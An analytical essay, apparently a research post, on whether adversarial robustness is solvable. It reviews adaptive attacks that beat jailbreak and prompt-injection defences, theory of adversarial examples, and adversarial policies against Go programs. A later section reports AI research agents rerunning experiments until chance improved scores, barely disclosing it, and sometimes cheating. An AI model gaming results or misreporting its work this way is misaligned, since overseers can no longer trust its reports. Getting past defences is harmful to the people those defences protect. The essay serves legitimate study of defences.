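Research on defending language models has repeated much of the history of image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. They adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

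One model with special training let through 2% of attacks in its original evaluation and 96% of the new ones. The most resistant of four filters that screen text for attacks failed 71% of the time. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario, but an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of these scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues blame the way researchers test defences. Many papers reuse a fixed list of old jailbreaks or run a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power, which Nasr and colleagues consider worse than the practice in research on image classifiers a decade ago. Automated testing is also harder for language models. Skilled people still often find weaknesses in them better than slow algorithms that need a lot of computation, whereas on images an algorithm that needs little computation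 does better than any person. Researchers do not yet have an equivalent of AutoAttack that they can run on language models to expose a bad defence.

These results are strong evidence against the twelve defences and weaker evidence about the best commercial systems. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, while leading developers combine several layers of defence. Most of the twelve came from research papers or were free tools, though one was a commercial filter from Google. But Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, so adding layers is not enough by itself.

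They also deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. By their standard, a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. The Institute instead measured the effort an attack required. A 40-fold rise in expert time is therefore compatible with a success rate above 90% for well-funded attackers, even without considering that the tests involved different systems.

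### Attack costs have risen, but the vulnerability remains

A developer can make jailbreaks harder to find without removing the weakness that makes them possible. Jailbreaks have clearly become harder to find, but only in hosted models from some companies, and mainly in the subjects those companies defend most heavily. Nobody has shown that the weakness is gone from any leading model. As with robust accuracy, surviving every attack tried does not prove that it is gone, and FAR.AI describes the test that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed as a floor rather than a certificate of safety.

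Davies similarly said in his talk that defenders had made real progress but that the field was still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. He thinks attacks will become more complex, as we would expect if models were becoming harder to attack but remained vulnerable.

Making attacks take more time and money counts towards Gleave and McLean's practical standard of preventing catastrophe, since an attack that no one has the resources to carry out is no threat. Whether it is enough depends on who is attacking and what they stand to gain. Neither seven hours of expert work nor $14,000 would stop a well-organised group. These requirements are more likely to deter people acting alone, who may lack the skill as well as the money.

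The damage from a successful attack matters too, as the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure the consequences of a jailbreak instead of only whether one exists. Without such a measure, a count of jailbreaks does not distinguish minor ones from disastrous ones.

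Making attacks harder can also delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute doubts that anyone can keep every model with a dangerous ability well defended, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers cannot yet use it easily. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the new models could attack.

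The protection from making closed models harder to break may be short-lived. The Institute cited estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model catches up, an attacker can switch to it, and the difficulty of breaking the better-defended model no longer matters much. An attacker can also switch when one company's hosted model is as capable as its rivals' and much easier to break.

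Gleave's view seems to have shifted with this evidence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the leaderboard, described him as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against people who want to use AI to cause great harm. Premise 1, that robustness has barely improved, was a reasonable description of language models when he and McLean published their essay in 2023. The best-defended models of 2026 are harder to attack, but attacks on them still work, so the premise is accurate for them only if improvement means that attacks stop working.

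## What a long record of failure shows about difficulty

Suppose premise 1 is true in the sense that attacks on the best models have never stopped working. According to premise 2, this means further effort will bring low returns. How strongly the past failures support that conclusion depends heavily on what one believed about the problem before they began.

Let p be the chance that researchers solve the problem in any one year, and assume it stays the same from year to year. Someone with no idea what p is might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each failed year then makes high values of p less believable. A problem with p = 50%, for example, would survive ten years of work less than once in a thousand times. Weighting each value of p by the chance that it would have produced n failures in a row gives the chance of success within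 the next m years:

$$1-\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} \;=\; 1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After ten failed years, the chance of success in the next ten is 1 − 11/21, or 48%. It falls only to 42% if we count thirteen failed years, from the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 to 2026.

The result changes if the problem might be impossible. Suppose we give impossibility a 50% chance and spread the other 50% evenly over p as before. Ten failures are certain if the problem is impossible, but have an average chance of 1 in 11 under the uniform prior. After ten failures, the odds are therefore 11 to 1 that the problem is impossible, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it can be solved. The chance of success in the next ten years falls to 48% of that, or about 4%.

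| Initial belief that the problem is impossible | Belief after ten failed years | Chance of success in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 48% |
| 1% | 10% | 43% |
| 10% | 55% | 21% |
| 50% | 92% | 4% |

The same ten failures are compatible with every row, so we can conclude little from the record alone. The conclusion depends mostly on how strongly one believed at the start that the problem was impossible, and that belief needs other evidence, such as mathematical results on what no model can achieve.

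A uniform prior is also very optimistic about solvable problems. It implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years, which is why failure counts so heavily against solvability in the last row. Someone who thought from the start that p could not exceed 10% would have expected a long wait. If they also started with a 50% belief that the problem was impossible, they would still see a 12% chance of success in the next ten years, three times the figure in the table.

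### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which ten do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in the essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), therefore measured difficulty in resources. He assumed that a problem has a threshold D and that researchers solve it once they have spent D, and not before. For many research problems, nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. As a rough approximation, he treated each doubling between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y as equally likely to contain D. The chance of success before spending z is then

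$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

If researchers spend effort z and fail, they can rule out every difficulty below z and scale up the probabilities of the rest. The chance that doubling the total effort will succeed becomes ln 2 / ln(y/z), where y is the effort needed for the hardest plausible version of the problem. This chance is 10% if y is 1,000 times z, and 30% if y is ten times z.

This model assumes that the problem will be solved by an upper limit, y, so failure makes the next doubling more likely to succeed. Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and gives every doubling the same chance of success. He warned that this distribution also assumes a solution exists, although some problems will turn out to be impossible.

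The return on each additional unit of effort falls roughly in proportion to 1/z, where z is the effort already spent, which is the usual reason for preferring neglected problems. Gleave and McLean marked robustness down on both neglectedness and tractability. Marking it down on both is fair if the failures lowered the probability that a solution exists. Otherwise, it risks counting the same effort twice.

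Effort can also grow. If yearly effort doubled every five years, the next decade would contain four times as much work as the last. If y is 1,000 times past effort, the chance of success in that decade would then be 23% instead of 10%.

Many defence papers failed, and if nine-tenths of past effort was wasted, researchers have explored less of the problem than their output suggests. But this is encouraging only if they waste less in future. Suppose the hardest plausible version of the problem needs 10,000 times the useful effort so far. Repeating the last decade's total effort with the same waste would give a 7.5% chance of success, compared with 26% if none of it were wasted. Croce and Hein's complaint about poor testing therefore weakens premise 2 only to the extent that testing has improved. Testing has improved for small changes to images, but much less for language models.

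### A bad approach or a hard problem

Failure can also mean that researchers chose the wrong approach. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the economist Nicholas Wu models someone who can keep working on an existing approach or spend resources to think of a new one. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. The solver sees only that nothing has worked yet, so they can't be sure whether their approach is flawed or just needs more time.

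The best strategy never returns to an abandoned approach if the problem's difficulty is known, but alternates between new and old approaches if it is unknown. Repeated failure suggests that the problem is hard, and a valid approach to a hard problem could easily have failed for a while, so an abandoned idea can become worth another try.

An example loosely based on Wu's model shows why the variety of failed approaches matters. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and half of all approaches are valid. A valid approach has a 30% chance of success each year on an easy problem and 3% on a hard one. Ten failed years on a single approach raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 63%. One failed year on each of ten independent approaches raises it to 81%, because it is unlikely that all ten were invalid.

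Robustness research seems to lie between these cases. Researchers have published dozens of defences, but many shared a flaw. For example, the seven gradient-masking defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner beat are closer to one failed idea than to seven. Adversarial training has also kept improving, and none of these all-or-nothing models can represent gradual progress.

### Returns when progress comes in small steps

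A research field contains many problems of different difficulty, and solving some of them is useful even if others remain. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that progress in such a field tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of total investment then produces about the same gain, so a field whose funding grows exponentially makes steady progress. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed the same law in 1978, after observing that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern in new drug approvals in the United States.

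On this view, needing ever more effort for each gain is normal in a maturing field and is weak evidence that a problem is unusually hard. Gains on CIFAR-10 did shrink, but partly because accuracy has a ceiling. If that ceiling is 90%, then from 2017 to 2019 researchers closed 34% of the remaining gap. They closed 23% of what was left in the next two years and 19% in the two after that. In 2024 alone they closed 14%, not counting the doubtful gain from MeanSparse. Measured this way, progress slowed much less than it did in raw scores.

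Cotton-Barratt's law is only a rough approximation, and he expects returns to be higher at the start of a field and lower near its end. But the law makes premise 2 ambiguous, because returns could be low compared with the field's early years or compared with other uses of the same money. Almost any established field is likely to have lower returns than it did in its early years. It would count against investing in robustness if the same money would achieve more elsewhere, but the record of one field cannot establish that.

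### Gleave and McLean's forecast

Gleave and McLean did not treat past failure as proof that robustness is impossible. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, they gave subjective probabilities for when researchers would solve robustness, relative to the arrival of AI that transforms the economy. By "solved" they meant that systems would be robust enough in practice to prevent catastrophe.

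| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20% |
| Solved after transformative AI | 45% |
| Never solved | 35% |

Gleave and McLean hope that an early solution could come from a new insight or from gradual gains as models become more capable. Pre-training on large amounts of data, for example, makes image classifiers more robust. They also suggest that today's models may be easy to fool because they understand so little. Even the Go program KataGo has trouble with positions that require careful counting. More intelligent systems might not have such gaps, but Gleave and McLean doubted this would happen within a decade, given the limited progress of the previous one.

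They think a later solution is more likely because the effort would be much larger. Once much of the world economy depends on vulnerable AI, spending on robustness could rival all current spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget. AI systems could also do part of the research. But they also find it natural to expect attack and defence to improve together, with neither winning. Humans can be manipulated too, as the victims of cults show, so human-level intelligence is evidently not enough to make a system robust.

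These figures are roughly what the simple model would give someone who expected transformative AI soon. If, after ten failed years, that person puts 35% on the problem being impossible and spreads the remaining 65% over future years as the uniform prior implies, the chance of success is 20% within five years and 31% within ten. Gleave and McLean did not derive their numbers this way, so the match does not confirm them. But the calculation shows that a low chance of success before a deadline can go with a good chance of success eventually. Their forecast gives a 65% chance of a solution at some point, and it supports the strong form of premise 2 mainly for people who think little time remains.

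### The comparison with cryptography

Gleave and McLean's main historical example of defence eventually succeeding is cryptography. People have used ciphers for thousands of years, and for most of that time others have broken them. In the Second World War, both the Allies and Germany read many of each other's messages. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. The Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has so far withstood intense study.

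An observer in 1970 who reasoned only from the record of broken ciphers would have been too pessimistic about later ones. Nobody has proved the Advanced Encryption Standard secure, but people trust it because skilled attackers have tried to break it for decades and failed. Gleave and McLean want this kind of practical security for AI.

But cryptographers had an advantage that robustness researchers lack. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. The older standard used 56-bit keys and the newer one uses at least 128 bits, so trying every key takes about 5 × 10²¹ times as long. Nothing comparable is known for neural networks. On the curve that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted, each small gain in robust accuracy takes the defender far more computation.

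Cryptographers can also choose the function they want to protect. A cipher can scramble a message in any way that the key can reverse, so its designers can pick an operation that resists attack. Machine learning developers can't swap their task for a more convenient one, because an image classifier has to agree with people about what pictures show, and a language model has to answer an enormous range of ordinary requests while refusing harmful ones.

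Cryptography is also an example selected for its eventual success, so it shows that a long run of failures can end but gives little evidence of how often that happens. Ordinary software, which Gleave and McLean also discuss, has become harder to attack over decades but still contains serious flaws. It may be the better guide to language models, whose best safeguards have so far made attacks harder but have not stopped them.

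### Research done by AI systems

All these estimates assume that future researchers will resemble past ones. AI systems that do research could break that assumption, as an example from mathematics shows. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. After 167 years without a proof, the uniform prior would have given about a 0.6% chance of success in the next year.

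A count of failed years was a poor guide here because the means of research had changed. The same could happen in robustness, but a proof is much easier to check than a defence. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes four checks that the proof passed within a day:

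- It proved the right statement, using a definition of the hypothesis that experts had already examined.
- The code compiled in full, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Two separate tools found that nobody had slipped in an altered definition or an extra assumption.
- Several independently written checking programs accepted the proof, one of them in just over three minutes.

Unlike a proof that has been checked, a defence that passes today's tests can still fail later, because an attacker can study it and look for something its designers missed. It has to withstand every attack its threat model allows, including those nobody has invented yet.

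Certified defences are a partial exception, because they come with a proof that no change within a stated bound can alter the model's answer. AI might speed up work on these defences, much as it has in mathematics. But the guarantees are still narrow. Gleave and McLean cite DensePure, a leading method in 2022, whose certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.8% to 54.6% when the permitted change tripled. For jailbreaks, even the first of the four checks is a problem, because nobody has written an exact definition of a harmful answer.

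Automated research on defences has begun. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of Claude agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including compliance with jailbreaks and with instructions hidden in data. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and built on those that scored best. Their methods improved results on all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models.

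Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The contest was uneven because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, such cheap trial and error could greatly increase the effort that goes into defences.

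It cannot yet show resistance to a determined attacker. The jailbreak tests that guided the agents used three fixed types of attack, and nobody designed new attacks against the finished models. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) did test automatically developed defences for AI agents against attackers who adapted. In one such test, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against the best of these defences, a small improvement on the 30.1% against the best defence designed by people.

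AI systems are also weaker at inventing methods than at tuning them. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to find a new training technique, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Two newer models that apparently knew the human method also fell short of it.

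This is one task, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. The evaluation organisation METR reached a similar view in November. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A ten-year forecast should therefore put little weight on what the models of mid-2026 could not invent.

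A more lasting worry is that automated researchers may exaggerate their results. Both of Epoch's models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they barely disclosed this in their write-ups, if at all. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly the same trick. Robustness research already has a long history of defences that looked good only because the tests were weak, and cheap automated research could add many more. Bowkis and colleagues warn of a wider danger for alignment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they rely on substitutes, and automated work could contain systematic errors that no one notices.

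Attacks are much easier to automate, because a computer can check whether one worked. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that the best AI agent of early 2025 could break 21% of a set of real published defences for image classifiers. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI research agents had produced stronger attacks on language models than any of the more than 30 existing methods tested. Gleave and McLean had predicted that automated research would help attackers as well as defenders.

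Defenders can also benefit from automated attacks by running them before release and training against whatever they find. That would address the weak testing that wasted so much earlier effort, so there is good reason to expect more progress in the next decade than in the last. There is less reason to expect a model that nobody can break, because attackers will have the same tools and can keep searching after release.

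## First explanation: robustness is intractable

A long record of failure counts heavily against a problem only if there was already reason to suspect that it was impossible. Several groups of theorists have looked for such reasons. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations for why every known classifier is vulnerable:

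1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

If the algorithm is the only thing missing, past failures are weak evidence that future attempts will fail. Theorists have proved versions of the other three possibilities, but only for data with particular properties. The dispute is mostly about whether real data have those properties.

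### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted slightly towards the label.

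Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a shift of 0.03. Each alone gives the right label only 51% of the time. Averaging them keeps the shift at 0.03 but reduces the noise to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average's shift is therefore three standard deviations, so it gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move that average to 0.03 on the wrong side. A classifier that relies on the average then falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%. The same attacker cannot flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

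A more sophisticated classifier faces the same choice. Suppose its clean accuracy is 99%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of those wrong. On those inputs, it must therefore follow the weak features at least 80% of the time. Now suppose an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right. The result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier mislabels it at least 80% of the time. It gets at most 20% of these inputs right, which is 19% of all inputs. The remaining inputs don't raise this limit, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong class.

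If p is the reliability of the strong feature, the general limit is

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\times(1-\text{clean accuracy})$$

With p = 95%, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy can have up to 95%. More data would not help, since the limit holds even for someone who knows the exact data distribution. But robustness in this example requires giving up only about five points of clean accuracy. The theorem rules out only the combination of robustness and near-perfect clean accuracy, and only if no robust feature is fully reliable.

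Real images do contain something like the weak features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found that standard datasets are full of patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. It is less clear that images lack fully reliable features. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real image classes are well separated. If every image lies more than 2ε from every image of another class, a classifier can correctly label each image and everything within ε of it without contradiction.

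Separation shows that a suitable classifier exists for the images in a dataset, but not that training will find one that works on new images. It also doesn't guarantee that every permitted change preserves the label. Some attacked CIFAR-10 images look like another class to people, even if no real photograph of that class is as close to the original image.

Today's models have not reached the limit of whatever trade-off exists between clean and robust accuracy. Between 2020 and 2024, robust models on CIFAR-10 improved on both, which would have been impossible if they had already been at that limit.

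### The need for more training data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes of points clustered around opposite centres. They chose the spread so that one example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. To achieve the same error rate under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, any learning algorithm needs about ε²√d examples, where d is the number of values in an input.

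The reason is that a learner who estimates a centre from n examples gets each of the d values slightly wrong. On an ordinary input these errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can push every value in the direction that makes them add up. In this task the noise in each value is about d^(1/4), and averaging over the examples reduces it to d^(1/4)/√n. The attack multiplies this by ε. The useful signal is about 1 per value, so the learner needs more than roughly ε²√d examples to keep the attack's effect below the signal.

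√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and about 388 for ImageNet images with 150,528 values. The theorem contains unknown constants, so these numbers show only how the extra data needed for robustness grows with d. Schmidt and colleagues also found that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning if every pixel is either black or white, because rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two removes any small change. This probably helps explain why robustness is easier to achieve on handwritten digits.

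Under common assumptions about the data, Bubeck and colleagues also proved that if a robust classifier exists, it can be learned from relatively few examples. But their method may need an enormous amount of computation, so the obstacle may be computing power rather than data.

On CIFAR-10, the best network of 2018 correctly labelled almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small. Training on generated images later improved robustness, which fits this idea, but the generators had learned from the same training images. So part of the apparent data shortage was evidently a lack of good ways to use the data researchers already had.

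### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that kept points on their own sphere found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

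In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if a model's errors all sit together around one pole, the region they cover must extend nearly to the equator, which puts it close to most points. For a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and an error rate μ, the greatest possible average distance to an error is roughly Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n. Here Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations above which a share μ of a bell curve lies. In 500 dimensions, the formula gives these distances:

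| Error rate | Greatest average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.28 |

Making errors 100 million times rarer increases the distance by less than a factor of three. The limit disappears only if the model makes no errors, which is possible here. A network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect solution given enough data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that yields an almost perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

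Networks also have more room to become robust on real images than on the spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. An ordinary network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its average distance was only 1.3. The network was therefore far more vulnerable than its error rate required.

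Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a related result for images, which they treated as points in a cube with one axis for each pixel value. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The share of its images that are misclassified, or that have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

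U is the class's highest density divided by the density of an even spread over the whole cube, so a class spread evenly over half of the cube has a U of 2. By the formula, at least 99.9% of that class's images are vulnerable at ε = 1, which is a small distance compared with the cube's longest diagonal of about 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

The formula guarantees much less for concentrated classes. If a class uses only half of the brightness range for each of its 3,072 values, U is at least 2^3072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 18. But an attack within the 8/255 bound moves an image by at most 1.7. Real classes are probably even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

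Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance. They attributed vulnerability more to the complexity of images than to the number of pixels, because CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of handwritten digits enlarged to almost the same number of values. They still suspected that the limits on robustness for complex images might be worse than people would intuitively expect.

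Later work developed the argument that adversarial examples may be avoidable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) concerns the role of data concentration, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial examples are not inevitable if each class is sufficiently localised. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection to the geometric proofs, which rely on most points in a high-dimensional region lying near its edge. Natural images might all lie near the centre, in which case geometry does not explain why small changes fool a network.

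### Computational hardness and external filters

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task in which a modest amount of data is enough to identify a robust classifier, and a linear rule for classifying unaltered inputs is easy to learn. But any algorithm that learns only from statistical averages over the data, as the standard procedure for training neural networks does, needs exponentially many averages to find the robust classifier.

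*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) drops the restriction to such algorithms and relies instead on a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, a robust classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. Wide separation between classes therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a robust classifier.

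Researchers designed both tasks to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs resembles them. Theorists have also proved that learning the functions computed by small neural networks is hard in the statistical-average model, yet developers routinely train useful networks. Worst-case hardness is weak evidence about the tasks people care about.

Cryptography also limits what filters around language models can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful prompts or answers can be computationally intractable for an external filter with no access to the model's internals. Roughly, an attacker can disguise a harmful request so that a powerful model can decode it but a filter with less computing power cannot distinguish it from a harmless one.

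This result is closer to real jailbreaks than the theorems about images, because it does not assume that changes to an input are small. It rules out a general guarantee from external filters, but it does not show how hard a particular product is to attack. Separate classifiers, for example, helped raise the expert time needed for a biological jailbreak about 40-fold. The result also leaves room for safeguards that use the model's internal signals, or training the model itself to refuse. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* similarly concludes that judgment has to be part of the intelligent system.

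### The size a robust model needs

A robust model may simply have to be very large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured a model's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. They proved that a model with p parameters that closely fits n examples with d values each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

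$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model can fit n examples with d-dimensional inputs using about n parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d. Keeping the constant small as d grows takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits the training data closely enough to fit part of that noise. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of the inputs stays close to its average on almost all of them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that without isoperimetry, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Developers might also avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model fits the noise.

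Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called the estimate highly speculative. It assumes that the images have a few thousand effective dimensions rather than about 200,000. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had between 100 million and a billion parameters. The network that later reached 71.0% robust accuracy has a billion, a tenth of the low end of their estimate.

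If the estimate is right, developers have not yet trained a network big enough to show whether ImageNet robustness is achievable. That would make past failures less informative, but a network that is big enough may still not be robust. The scaling studies on CIFAR-10 found that increasing network size alone brings small gains.

### How much of image space networks assign to each class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked for a cause inside trained networks. For each class, they considered the set of all images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%, then estimated how many dimensions the samples filled.

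Their first measure, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation in each direction, the ratio is

$$\frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The first measure equals 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if CIFAR-10 images vary equally in every direction. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class scored about 3,060, while real photographs of a class scored about 10. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for photographs. On either measure, the network confidently labels as cats a vast range of images that look like noise to people.

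An image is hard to keep far from a region that extends in nearly every direction. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rises from a few to 3,072. An attacker then has to change an image only slightly to push it into the wrong class.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions. The most robust ones scored about 250 on the first measure and 150 on the second, still far higher than the scores for photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples started to look like horses, dogs and deer. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

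This is a correlation, and the study did not vary the dimension directly to test whether robustness changed. The sampling method may also produce part of the result. Slightly changing random noise is enough to make an easily fooled network confident, so that network's samples stay close to random noise, which varies in every direction. The measured dimension could then partly reflect the vulnerability it is meant to explain.

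The finding is better read as identifying a quantity to reduce than as evidence that robustness is intractable. Adversarial training has already reduced the dimension more than tenfold, though it wasn't designed to, and Salvatore and colleagues expect other training methods could lower it further. If their hypothesis is right, researchers could train directly for lower dimension and test whether robustness improves.

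### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a different internal cause. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and their combined effect can switch on a feature that should be off.

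In small artificial networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that increasing superposition made the networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. ResNet18, an image classifier, also showed indirect signs of less superposition after adversarial training. A strong attack raised the number of active features in its last stage from about 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

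If superposition is the main cause, they argue, a trade-off is unavoidable, because a network can represent fewer features when they don't overlap. A larger network could presumably recover some of that capacity. On this account, too, robustness would be possible but would take substantial resources.

### Superhuman Go programs

Becoming more capable does not necessarily make a model robust. Go is a good test because the best programs play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo, which was searching deeply enough to be superhuman. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

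The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to defend in time. Expert players learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers began training it on such positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests this defence and two others. The table shows how well new attackers did against the first two, and how much training computation they used compared with the defender.

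| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Training on positions from known attacks | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 6% |
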